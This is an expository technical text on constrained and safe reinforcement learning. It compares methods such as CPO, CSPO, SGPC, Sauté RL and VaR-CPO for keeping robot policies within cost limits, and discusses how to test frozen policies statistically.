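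CSPO's correction is zero whenever the policy meets the limit, so it doesn't change which policy is best, but it also doesn't damp the half of each swing below the limit. The proof guarantees that an update reduces a violation only if the violation exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\alpha$. For smaller violations, the reward term can outweigh the correction, and the slow multiplier has to remove the remaining violation.

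CSPO kept its final cost below the limit of 25 on all nine tasks in the comparison. Its rewards were often close to APPO's, such as 23.8 against 23.1 on PointGoal. On Hopper, its reward was 1,692 against APPO's 1,230, and its cost was only 7.

The clearer gain was that the cost returned to the limit sooner after a violation. On average this took 5 to 26 epochs with PPO-Lagrangian, depending on the task, compared with 5 to 13 with PID control, 3 to 5 with APPO and 2 to 8 with CSPO. APPO was faster than CSPO on three of the nine tasks. Most of the improvement over PPO-Lagrangian therefore seems to come from having an immediate correction, and adjusting it for steepness adds less.

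Although PID control recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian, it had more violations on seven of the nine tasks. This can happen to any method that holds the mean cost exactly at the limit, because small random errors then push it over the limit about half the time.

### A penalty that starts before the limit

The ordinary multiplier rises only after a violation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, replace it with a barrier that penalises a policy for coming close to the limit. (They call the method PCPO, but it is unrelated to projection-based CPO.) For a forecast excess $g$, the penalty is

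$$\varphi(g) = \begin{cases} -\frac{1}{\tau}\ln(-g) & \text{if } g \le -1/\tau^2, \\[2pt] \tau g - \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\frac{1}{\tau^2} + \frac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The slope of this curve acts as the multiplier. If the policy's cost is below the limit by a margin $m$, the slope is $1/(\tau m)$, up to a maximum of $\tau$. With $\tau = 1$, the multiplier is 0.1 at a margin of 10, 0.5 at a margin of 2, and 1 at any margin of 1 or less, including when the policy violates the limit. An ordinary logarithmic barrier becomes infinite at the limit, but the straight section of this curve keeps the penalty finite, so the method still works if the policy exceeds the limit.

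The penalty depends only on the current forecast, so it has no memory that could cause a delayed cycle, but it makes the policy settle short of the limit. In the two-action example, the best policy chooses the rewarding action with probability 0.5, but the barrier makes it settle at 0.4 when $\tau = 10$ and 0.49 when $\tau = 100$. This lowers the reward by $1/\tau$, which is also the upper bound on the loss that Yang, Wang and colleagues derive for one constraint without an exploration bonus.

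A large $\tau$ can bring back oscillation in another form. At $\tau = 100$, the weight on cost rises from 1 to 100 as the probability goes from 0.49 to 0.4999. Simple gradient steps settle only if the learning rate is below 0.02, and at 0.1 they jump back and forth across the limit. The actual algorithm uses a trust region, which prevents jumps that large, but a steep barrier still makes the update sensitive to small forecast errors.

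The main experiments trained four robots under speed limits with six seeds. The table gives the final cost and the 95% confidence interval for the mean:

| Robot | Limit | TRPO-Lagrangian | APPO | Preemptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 259 ± 40 | 249 ± 4 | 239 ± 3 |
| Walker | 333 | 295 ± 61 | 336 ± 8 | 313 ± 18 |
| Ant | 465 | 467 ± 110 | 460 ± 4 | 449 ± 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 515 ± 294 | 449 ± 4 | 432 ± 16 |

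With the preemptive penalty, costs ended 3% to 6% below every limit, as expected of a barrier. Its results varied far less between runs than those of TRPO-Lagrangian, but APPO's varied no more than its own on three of the four robots. Its advantage over APPO was in reward, which was 8% to 28% higher. The barrier may not explain all of that gain, because the method also gives a bonus near the limit for actions that strongly affect the cost, to encourage exploration there. Yang, Wang and colleagues also report lower costs than the rival methods in tests on unseen seeds.

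### Safer actions as training targets

Off-policy methods, which learn from stored experience, can also oscillate because they rely heavily on their critics. As the multiplier falls, reward often pulls the policy back over the limit before the critics have learned much about safe behaviour. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses this with a safety-guiding policy constraint.

For each stored situation, SGPC makes small random changes to the action the current policy would choose, 15 on speed-limit tasks and 63 on navigation tasks. It scores the original and each changed action by predicted excess cost plus a penalty for distance from the original. If a changed action has the lowest score, training pulls the policy towards it. SGPC does this only during training, so it never overrides an action while the robot is running.

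A second multiplier sets the strength of the pull. It rises whenever SGPC finds a safer action nearby and never falls. If the policy leaves the safe region again, the pull returns at full strength, whereas an ordinary multiplier would first have to build up. But if the second multiplier rises too far early in training, it stays too high.

SGPC also depends on the cost critic. It subtracts the critic's average error, estimated from the latest episodes, but this can't correct errors concentrated near hazards. It also applies the limit to the predicted cost of every stored situation, whereas an ordinary limit covers only the average over episodes. The coin-tossing robot described at the start, with costs of 40 and 10, meets an average limit of 25, but SGPC would keep steering it away from the route that costs 40. We should therefore expect costs well below the limit.

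### What needs tuning

The methods differ in how many new settings they need and in whether anyone has tested their finished policies:

| Method | Added settings | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PID control | Three gains and the smoothing of their inputs | Training data; frozen policies in one later comparison |
| APPO | Strength of the quadratic term | Training data |
| CSPO | Share $\alpha$; bounds and smoothing for the slope estimate | Training data |
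| Preemptive penalty | Steepness $\tau$; weight and range of the bonus | Training data; unseen seeds |
| SGPC | Number and size of trial changes; distance charge; mixing weight; second learning rate | Frozen policies, 500 episodes per method |

A method with more settings is not necessarily harder to tune. PID control has three gains, but the proportional term made the results much less sensitive to the integral gain, $K_I$. When Stooke and colleagues also scaled the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient, multiplying all rewards by 10 or 0.1 hardly changed the learning curves. SGPC gave similar results with trial change sizes from 0.02 to 0.5, and using more trial changes did not consistently improve them.

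CSPO's main setting, $\alpha$, needs more care. The experiments set it to 0.85 for speed-limit tasks and 0.3 for navigation tasks, because violations tend to be larger and more sudden in the speed-limit tasks. *CSPO* also tests an automatic rule that sets $\alpha$ to the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, divided by the limit, up to a maximum of 1. With a limit of 25, a cost of 30 gives an $\alpha$ of 0.2. This rule was about as safe as the fixed values but did not consistently earn more reward.

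### Results on frozen policies

Liu and colleagues trained five policies per method on eight tasks with a limit of 25, then ran each for 100 episodes without further learning. They added SGPC to two standard off-policy algorithms, SAC and TD3. The table gives the mean cost and standard deviation for the SAC versions:

| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID control | SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 22.1 ± 32.9 | 27.9 ± 42.3 | 7.0 ± 8.7 |
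| HalfCheetah | 195.3 ± 389.3 | 3.0 ± 6.7 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hopper | 17.1 ± 34.1 | 34.1 ± 68.1 | 4.0 ± 6.9 |
| Walker2d | 27.1 ± 36.9 | 17.1 ± 22.1 | 1.5 ± 3.1 |
| Humanoid | 0.5 ± 4.3 | 8.9 ± 25.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| PointGoal | 21.3 ± 24.4 | 26.5 ± 24.0 | 12.6 ± 16.7 |
| CarGoal | 25.9 ± 25.5 | 23.1 ± 24.6 | 13.0 ± 18.5 |
| PointButton | 26.9 ± 46.7 | 22.0 ± 27.4 | 14.4 ± 19.6 |

SGPC met the limit on every task with both TD3 and SAC. Across the two base algorithms, PID control exceeded the limit in 5 of 16 cases, slightly better than the ordinary multiplier, which exceeded it in 7. On PointGoal, however, SAC earned a reward of 26.2 with PID control and 20.6 with the ordinary multiplier, which is evidence against a general weakness of PID control in navigation.

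Some of the largest standard deviations probably come from single bad policies. If four of five policies have no cost and the fifth has the same high cost in every episode, the standard deviation is exactly twice the mean. The ordinary multiplier's results on HalfCheetah and Hopper fit this pattern, and so does PID control's result on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, the bad policy would have a cost of nearly 1,000, which means breaking the speed limit at almost every step. Someone who trained only one policy would have had a one-in-five chance of getting the bad one.

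Liu and colleagues also tested CPO, which exceeded the limit on six of the eight tasks. Its mean cost was 61 on Hopper, 45 on Walker2d, and 30 on CarGoal, where the standard deviation was 109. But these runs lasted only 1 or 3 million steps, and CPO was still improving on several tasks, so the results are weak evidence about fully trained CPO policies.

The plots of test cost during training are consistent with the final results. Once SGPC's cost had settled, it generally stayed below 25 and varied less than the other methods' costs. But each curve is an average over five seeds, which can hide swings within a run.

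Some of SGPC's advantage comes from aiming for a lower cost. On PointGoal, PID control with a stricter limit achieved about the same result. TD3 with PID control and a limit of 15 had a cost of 11.5 ± 14.3 and a reward of 24.4, while TD3 with SGPC and a limit of 25 had a cost of 9.6 ± 12.6 and a reward of 23.3. On Walker2d, however, PID control with a limit of 15 still had a cost of 19.2 ± 31.6, while SGPC with a limit of 25 had a cost of 11.7 ± 7.2 and earned more reward.

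SGPC was not always reliable under stricter limits. When the limit on PointGoal fell from 25 to 15, the mean reward of the SAC version dropped from 25.6 to 19.4 and its standard deviation rose from 1.4 to 10.0. These figures would fit four policies that worked normally and one that had learned almost nothing.

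## Why can a policy that meets its limit on average fail in a new episode?

Suppose training has settled and the robot, with its policy frozen, has a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 500 in the other 5%. The average cost is 25, which meets the limit. Steadier training would not remove the bad episodes, because CPO constrains only the average cost, and this policy already satisfies that constraint.

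A limit $d$ on average cost restricts bad episodes a little. Cost can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality the share of episodes with a cost of $a$ or more is at most $d/a$. With a limit of 25, at most half of all episodes can have a cost of 50 or more, and at most 5% can have a cost of 500 or more.

### Where the cost falls

Some episodes can exceed the limit because of the policy itself, not just by chance, since a policy under an average limit does best by incurring cost wherever it brings the most reward. Suppose the robot starts equally often at A and B, and from each it can take a short cut with 50 hazard steps or a safe route with none. The short cut adds 10 to the reward from A but only 2 from B. With an average limit of 25 hazard steps, the best policy always takes the short cut from A and never from B. Its average cost is 25, but every episode that starts at A has a cost of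 50.

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) observed this pattern on a double-pendulum balancing task, which they designed so that safety and performance conflict. They set a cost limit of 40, trained policies with five seeds and tested them on 100 episodes. The policies trained with CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely between episodes. They favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others, and in some episodes they behaved much like a policy trained without a limit.

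The pendulum's physics are deterministic, so random disturbances can't explain the spread. Differences between the five training runs may have added to it. Steadier training could reduce that part of the spread, but it would not stop a policy from performing worse from some starting positions than from others.

Sootla and colleagues also ran tests on Safety Gym's Point and Car robots. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian lowered the average cost but not the variance of the cost, and episodes far above the limit remained common. However, the limit equalled the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so a policy could meet it while ignoring safety. The result is therefore weak evidence about CPO's worst episodes under a tight limit.

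Guarantees on the average cost of penalty methods also don't ensure that a given episode stays within the limit. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) prove such a guarantee for their multiplier, but add that it does not make any single policy or episode safe.

### A budget that the policy can see

An ordinary policy doesn't observe how much cost it has already incurred in an episode. A robot with 24 hazard steps behind it therefore behaves just like one with none. Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes. As a share of the limit $d$, it starts at $z_0 = 1$ and changes by

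$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{c_t}{d}.$$

The experiments used this undiscounted version. After 20 hazard steps with a limit of 25, $z$ is 0.2. If $z$ falls below zero, the agent receives a fixed penalty $n$ instead of its ordinary reward at every later step.

With an infinite penalty, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1, provided that some policy can. In practice the penalty, $n$, must be finite. On the double pendulum, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the limit, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased that number again. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, since the task's own costs lie between 0 and 1.

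The method changes the environment, not the learning algorithm, so it works with PPO, TRPO and SAC. On a task where a single pendulum has to swing upright, all three kept every test episode within the limit with it, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded the limit in some episodes. In Safety Gym, a few episodes still exceeded the limit. Most episodes earned as much reward as TRPO-Lagrangian's, but the average was lower because the policy left much of the task undone in a few episodes to stay safe.

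Sootla and colleagues also kept the penalty but removed the remaining budget from the policy's inputs. On the double pendulum, the policy became too cautious, left part of its budget unused and performed much worse. It still did well on the swing-up task, where all episodes start from nearly the same position. The budget therefore runs down in much the same way each time, and the policy doesn't need it as an input.

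Showing the policy its budget also lets one policy serve several limits. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and it stayed within test budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than a policy trained only with a budget of 60.

Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. It also controls how often episodes exceed the limit, but not by how much. Once an episode is over budget, the agent receives $n$ at every step whatever it does, so it has no reason to stop at a cost of 26 instead of 500.

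### Limits on the tail

A designer who can tolerate a few bad episodes can limit the tail of the cost distribution. A value-at-risk (VaR) limit caps the probability that an episode's cost reaches a threshold. A conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) limit caps the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%.

A policy can meet a VaR limit and still fail a CVaR limit. The robot with a cost of 500 in 5% of its episodes meets a VaR limit that lets 5% of episodes reach a cost of 100 or more, because VaR ignores how far those episodes go beyond the threshold. It fails a CVaR limit of 100 on the worst 5% of episodes, because their average cost is 500. VaR suits failures that either happen or don't, such as a flat battery, while CVaR suits damage that grows with the cost.

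A CVaR limit can still leave many bad episodes. Sootla and colleagues added one to a Lagrangian method to approximate safety in every episode. The resulting method failed on a task where a robot arm has to avoid an unsafe region. On the Point and Car robots it came close to Sauté RL, but a significant number of episodes still had high costs.

Tangri and Calliess extended CPO to VaR limits. Their algorithm, VaR-CPO, requires

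$$P(C \ge \rho) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is an episode's cost, $\rho$ the threshold and $\varepsilon$ the permitted probability. Estimating this probability by counting failures gives the algorithm little to learn from, since most episodes contain none. VaR-CPO instead uses the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also known as Cantelli's inequality. For a cost with mean $\mu$ below $\rho$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

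$$P(C \ge \rho) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\rho - \mu)^2}.$$

Keeping the right-hand side at or below $\varepsilon$ is therefore enough, and this amounts to

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1} \;\le\; \rho.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the square root is about 4.4, so the mean has to lie at least 4.4 standard deviations below the threshold. If $\rho$ is 100 and $\sigma$ is 10, the highest permitted mean is about 56. It is this low because the condition has to hold for every distribution. A designer who knew that the cost followed a bell curve could allow a mean of about 84.

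The condition is also strict for the robot with costs of 0 and 500. Its costs have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 109, so it meets the condition only if $\rho$ is at least 500.

To control the standard deviation, VaR-CPO needs the expected square of the episode's cost, which it has to break down into contributions from single steps. It does this by adding the cost so far, $y_t$, to what the agent observes. Without discounting,

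$$C^2 = \sum_t \big(c_t^2 + 2\,y_t\,c_t\big).$$

A hazard step after 10 earlier ones adds $1 + 20 = 21$, the difference between $11^2$ and $10^2$. The same step at the start of an episode adds only 1. Hazard steps therefore count more in episodes already going badly, which isn't the case under an ordinary average limit.

The inequality doesn't apply when the mean cost is at or above $\rho$, so VaR-CPO then switches to an ordinary CPO update that limits the mean to $\rho$. VaR-CPO also depends on a good estimate of the variance, which rare episodes can dominate. If 5% of episodes have a cost of 500 and the rest have none, a batch of thirty has a 21% chance of containing only zero-cost episodes, which makes the sampled mean and variance both zero.

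Tangri and Calliess tested VaR-CPO on IcyLake, a 4 × 4 grid of snow and ice tiles where at most 5% of episodes may reach a total cost of 15. Each snow tile costs 2. Each ice tile costs 0.5, with a 10% chance of a slip that adds 10, so it costs 1.5 on average. Six snow tiles always cost 12, while six ice tiles cost 9 on average. But two slips on the ice bring the total to 23, and the chance of at least two is about 11%, which exceeds the 5% limit. CPO took the ice and VaR-CPO took the snow. A PPO method with a CVaR limit met the requirement on average but sometimes broke it.

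In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has to run with at most a 10% chance of draining its battery, while noise disturbs its actions. With a large battery, only the robot trained with VaR-CPO never ran out. With a small battery, which the untrained robot usually drained, only VaR-CPO both controlled battery use and learned to run well.

The comparison favours VaR-CPO, which learned from the energy used at every step, while CPO received a cost only when the battery was flat. Some of VaR-CPO's advantage may come from this richer signal. The robot had no failures although 10% were permitted, which suggests it could have run faster. The curves come from five seeds.

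### Running the policy without its randomness

CPO trains a policy that samples its actions from a probability distribution, but engineers often run the finished policy by always taking the most likely action or the distribution's mean. This makes it a different policy with a different expected cost.

Switching from sampling to always choosing the most likely option can break a limit that the trained policy met exactly on average. Suppose a short route has 30 hazard steps, a detour has 10, and the limit is an average of 25 per episode. If the short route earns more reward, the best policy takes it three quarters of the time. Always choosing the most likely route then gives 30 hazard steps in every episode. If the short route had 50 hazard steps instead, the best policy would take it only three eighths of the time, so the most likely route would be the detour, with 10 hazard steps.

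When the constraint is a speed limit, removing the randomness from a policy's actions will often lower the cost. Suppose noise in the actions makes a robot's speed vary around its mean in a bell curve, and each step above the speed limit has a cost of 1. To break the speed limit on at most 25 steps in 1,000, the robot needs a mean speed about two standard deviations below it. Without the noise, the robot stays at that mean speed and has no cost. This could explain why FCPO's cost on HalfCheetah fell so sharply when Sun and colleagues tested it without random actions. The cost may not always fall, since a robot may also run faster without noise disturbing its stride.

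Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treat the random policy as a deterministic one plus noise. Suppose that changing the action by one unit at a single step changes the episode's expected cost by at most $L$. For an episode of $T$ steps, $m$ motors and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each, their assumptions imply

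$$\big|J_C^{\text{random}} - J_C^{\text{deterministic}}\big| \le L\,T\,\sigma\sqrt{m}.$$

If $L$ is 0.1, the cost for a robot with two motors and 1,000 steps could change by up to 14 at $\sigma = 0.1$, but only by 1.4 at $\sigma = 0.01$. Reducing the noise before the end of training narrows the gap. A designer could also subtract the bound from the limit. $L$ is hard to bound when the cost jumps at a threshold, because a robot running exactly at a speed limit can go from no violations to a violation at every step after a tiny change.

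Montenegro and colleagues also prove that, under conditions on the problem and the noise, their penalty method C-PG can learn with noise and still converge to the best deterministic policy that meets the limit, a guarantee CPO lacks. In the example with a 30-step short route, even that policy has to take the detour every time and give up the extra reward.

Randomness can make a policy safer when its cost estimates are wrong. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares random and deterministic policies that learn from a fixed set of data, and finds that the random ones perform much better. The paper suggests that this is because a deterministic policy always repeats a mistaken choice. In its example, a policy mistakenly gives its highest probability, one half, to an action with a cost of 10. The expected cost is 5 if the policy chooses actions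 at random according to their probabilities, and 10 if it always takes the most probable one.

Neither comparison isolates the effect for CPO. That would require running the same frozen policy with and without randomness from the same starting states. Steadier training can't remove the gap, because the training cost curve would still measure only the random version of the policy.

### Layouts that training left out

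Steadier training can't help when the environment changes, because the limit applies only to training conditions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the dependence on the environment explicit by writing the expected cost as $J_c(\pi, f)$, where $f$ describes how the environment responds to actions.

An agent can also fail when the rules stay the same but it has trained in too few environments. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents on 5 × 5 grids with one goal and one cell of lava. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and entering the lava earned −1, with no separate cost limit. Training and test grids came from the same distribution, but no test grid appeared in training.

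Agents that performed perfectly on the training grids still walked into lava on new ones, and a standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, did so even after training on 1,000 grids. Safety Gym partly avoids this problem by shuffling the layout in every episode. A designer with a few dozen scanned buildings can't do the same, so a cost limit would apply only to those buildings.

Kenton and colleagues tried two remedies on the grids. One averaged the value estimates of nine separately trained networks, so that a single network's mistake mattered less. The other used a classifier trained to recognise and block dangerous actions. Both reduced the number of catastrophes, but when trained on more than 100 grids, the agent with the classifier solved fewer new grids than the standard agent. The classifier may have blocked too many safe actions.

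Similar remedies hardly helped in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. On new levels, the five agents combined had about as many catastrophes as a single agent, probably because a bad jump leads to the lava several steps later, when the agent can no longer change course.

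With 10 training levels, disagreement between the five agents' value estimates still helped to predict a fall one step ahead, so the agent could have called for human help. It was less useful for predicting falls within ten steps, when help would have been more likely to arrive in time.

### Learning new hazards without retraining

A network whose parameters stay fixed during testing can still adapt to a new layout if it receives a record of its earlier episodes there. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) introduces such an agent, SCARED. Its inputs include past states, actions, rewards and costs, and the budget for the rest of the episode. Its behaviour changes as the record grows.

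Training penalises every episode whose expected cost is over the limit, and a lower cost in a later episode can't offset the excess. But each episode's limit applies to the average cost over many possible runs, so a single run can still exceed it.

Moeini and colleagues deliberately made the test layouts unlike the training ones. In training, obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre of the map, where the agent starts, but in the test they were mostly near the edges. One environment was a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles, in which the agent could sense only its own position. Others used the Point and Car robots without sensors for hazards or goals.

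SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell over successive test episodes in every environment. Nearly all episodes stayed within the budget, and a larger budget led to bolder behaviour. An agent trained to imitate the training histories of PPO-Lagrangian did fairly well on the grid, but with the Point and Car robots its reward improved while its cost did not fall. SafeMeta, which updates its parameters during the test, got high rewards on the speed-limit tasks without reducing violations.

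The method needs training on many related tasks and works better with a long record. The agent also finds hidden obstacles by hitting them, so it can't protect a robot when even the first collision would do too much damage.

### Damaged robots and new tasks

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested CPO in changing environments. They removed or restored legs of the HalfCheetah and Ant robots every million steps and kept the speed limit the same. They also trained a robot arm to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug, switching tasks every two million steps. All agents kept learning throughout.

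The table gives the average total cost per task over five seeds. Forgetting is the reward an agent had lost when it returned to a task, as a share of the reward it had gained by learning that task.

| Method | Cheetah, cost | Cheetah, forgetting | Ant, cost | Ant, forgetting | Arm, cost | Arm, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 7,368 | 0.24 | 9,181 | 0.02 | 112,210 | 89% |
| CPO | 496 | 0.59 | 886 | 0.30 | 68,818 | 85% |
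| PPO-Lagrangian | 831 | 0.28 | 1,010 | 0.00 | 55,758 | 12% |
| PID control | 577 | 0.24 | 801 | 0.01 | 18,057 | 1% |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.18 | 312 | 0.05 | 25,014 | 14% |

CPO kept its cost far below PPO's on the two running robots, but it forgot more than any other method in the table. On Ant, it forgot more partly because it had learned faster and so had more to forget. Among the methods with a safety mechanism, only CPO usually completed the task with the arm, but its cost there varied so much between seeds and tasks that the standard deviation exceeded the mean.

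CPO's cost jumped when the arm's task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same, and it jumped again when the button task returned. Just after a change, the agent still runs the policy it learned on the previous task, so these jumps give a rough idea of how a frozen policy would have behaved, though a frozen policy would have had no chance to recover.

Coursey and colleagues' method, Safe EWC, avoided the jump. It subtracts five times the cost from the reward and penalises changes to network parameters that were important for earlier tasks. The subtraction seems to provide nearly all of the safety. On HalfCheetah, protecting the parameters alone reduced PPO's cost only from 7,368 to 6,423, while adding the subtraction reduced it to 393. With the arm, however, Safe EWC completed only 14% of its tasks.

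Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost penalty to the training loss instead of the reward. This probably had no effect at all, because the results match those without a cost penalty in every digit. A measured cost doesn't depend on the network's current parameters, so adding it to the loss leaves the gradient unchanged. The researchers suggest instead that the penalty was too weak in the loss to improve safety.

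### Training on altered dynamics

If a designer knows roughly how conditions may change, the agent can train on those changes in advance. The simplest way is to vary the physics at random between episodes. With an ordinary cost limit, however, the policy still only has to meet the limit on average. Suppose half the training episodes have a dry floor and half a slippery one. A policy with a cost of 10 on the dry floor and 40 on the slippery one meets a limit of 25, but it will exceed that limit on any day when the floor stays slippery.

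A stricter approach applies the limit to the worst case in a chosen set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible dynamics:

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} J_C(\pi, f) \le d.$$

The robot's cost on the slippery floor then has to be at most 25. If it can't tell which floor it is on, it has to drive just as carefully on the dry one, where its cost will be below 25. A wider set gives more protection but lowers the reward, and if the set is too wide, no policy may meet the limit.

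Tail limits can serve a similar purpose. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) restricts how low the reward may fall in the worst episodes, to make the policy less sensitive to disturbed observations and dynamics. This restriction may lower the policy's expected reward when there are no disturbances, and can't raise it above that of the best unrestricted policy.

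Disturbances in training are most informative when the test includes them too. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) adds noise of about 5% of the action range to every action in both training and testing. This tests how well a policy handles noise it was trained on, but a heavier load or a missing leg would need separate tests.

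## How can instability be told apart from chance in testing?

A frozen policy's test result depends partly on which episodes the test includes. In the example at the start, the robot's last policy had a mean cost of 40 over ten episodes, against a limit of 25. If the costs of single episodes have a standard deviation of 30, that mean has a standard error of $30/\sqrt{10} \approx 9.5$. The excess of 15 is only about 1.6 standard errors, so a policy whose true mean cost is 25 would average 40 or more in roughly one test out of eighteen.

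### What a small test can miss

Rare failures are easier still to overlook. If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of episodes, a test of $n$ episodes misses it entirely with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.05$ and $n = 10$ this is 0.60. Bringing it below 5% takes

$$n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

or 59 episodes. For a failure in 1% of episodes the number is 299, and in general it is about $3/p$.

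| Test episodes | Standard error of the mean cost | Chance of missing a 5% failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 30 | 5.5 | 21% |
| 59 | 3.9 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | Practically zero |

The standard errors assume a standard deviation of 30, which can be badly wrong when failures are rare. The earlier robot, which has a cost of 500 in 5% of its episodes, has a standard deviation of 109. Its mean cost in a ten-episode test will be 0 about 60% of the time, 50 about 32% of the time, and 100 or more otherwise, so it will never be close to the true mean of 25.

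Published tests are often small. Eckel and colleagues trained CPO on PointGoal with three seeds and ran each finished policy for ten episodes. The mean cost was 42.6, and the worst half of the episodes averaged 85.2, exactly twice the mean, so the other half had no cost. During training, the same runs had averaged only about 10 hazard steps per episode. The policies may have got worse towards the end of training, or a few bad layouts may have produced most of the test cost, and thirty episodes are too few to tell which.

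Milosevic and colleagues tested C-TRPO on ten episodes for each of five seeds. With a standard deviation of 30 between episodes, the difference between two means of 50 episodes has a standard error of 6, so chance could explain the gap between the team's two results for C-TRPO on PointGoal.

### More episodes or more training runs?

Fifty episodes from five training runs are worth less than fifty independent episodes, because each run produces a different policy. If the true mean costs of the runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$ and single episodes have one of $\sigma_w$, then with $S$ runs and $n$ episodes per run

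$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{S\,n}}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation is $\sigma_b = 10$ between training runs and $\sigma_w = 30$ between episodes within a run. Five runs with ten episodes each give a standard error of 6.2, but ignoring the variation between runs would give 4.2. Testing each of the five runs on 1,000 episodes lowers the standard error only to 4.5. Twenty runs with ten episodes each lower it to 3.1, but require four times as much training.

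In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how much the number of runs matters by training seven safe-learning methods (none of them CPO) and ordinary PPO with 20 seeds on eight simulated tasks. The 95% confidence interval of the final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and adding more seeds helped little after that. On the hardest tasks it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds, because some runs failed to learn anything useful. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree, so close agreement between three runs is weak evidence that an algorithm is steady.

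*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) calculates its intervals from five training runs rather than from the much larger number of episodes. It also keeps a run that collapsed. Dropping such a run would hide the instability that the test should detect.

### Which policy gets tested

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. When the cost swings during training, even a very long test of the last checkpoint is weak evidence of how the one saved a few updates earlier performs.

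Choosing the checkpoint with the best score is unreliable because noise makes that checkpoint look better than it is. Suppose five checkpoints all have a true mean cost of 28 and each gets a ten-episode test. If the errors follow a bell curve, the lowest score will be about 17 on average. There is a 91% chance that at least one checkpoint will appear to meet the limit of 25, although none does.

*BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for simulated humanoid robots, tested about 20 checkpoints from each training run on 100 episodes each. The best checkpoint's success rate was 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points higher than the average of the last five, depending on the learning method. Some of that gap may be real, but if all 20 checkpoints had a true success rate of 50%, luck alone would put the best score about 9 points above the average. The benchmark therefore scores each run by the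 average of its last five checkpoints, a rule fixed in advance.

The last policy may be worse than an earlier one. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a standard algorithm on simulated control tasks and found that common ways of choosing a policy could pick one much worse than the best reached during training. They recommend choosing on separate validation episodes, within a fixed computing budget. Their study concerns reward, but when there is also a cost limit, choosing an unsafe policy because of a lucky test is usually a more serious mistake than missing the policy with the highest reward.

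Retesting a chosen checkpoint on new episodes removes the bias that comes from selecting it for a good score. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten episodes to choose a checkpoint from each of ten training runs, then measures each chosen checkpoint on 1,000 further episodes. Ten episodes are a poor basis for the choice, but any lucky scores in them are kept out of the published result. The paper also reports the share of safe episodes and the largest violation. The largest violation tends to grow with the length of the test, so it is comparable only between tests of equal length.

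### A test that separates the sources

The designer should decide before training when it will stop and which late checkpoints to test. Suppose the designer trains five policies for 10 million steps each, then tests the last five checkpoints of each policy for 100 episodes per checkpoint, on seeds not used in training, tuning or selection. At 1,000 steps per episode, the 2,500 test episodes take 2.5 million steps, which is 5% of the number used in training.

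A tester can then compare the spread between checkpoints with the spread that chance would produce. With 100 episodes per checkpoint, chance alone gives the checkpoint means a standard deviation of 3. If the means within a run have a standard deviation of 8, the policies' true costs have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{8^2 - 3^2} \approx 7.4$, so the training was unsteady. With ten episodes per checkpoint, chance alone would give 9.5, so a spread of 8 would not be a sign of instability. A standard deviation from five values is a rough estimate, so averaging the variances over the five runs helps.

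Testing only the last checkpoint of each run would confuse swings within a run with differences between runs. In this example, the five results would have a spread of about 8 even if every run went through the same swings at different times, so some seeds would look good and others bad. Averaging five checkpoints per run cuts that spread to about 3.6, provided the checkpoints' positions in the swing are unrelated. Any larger spread probably comes from differences between the runs themselves.

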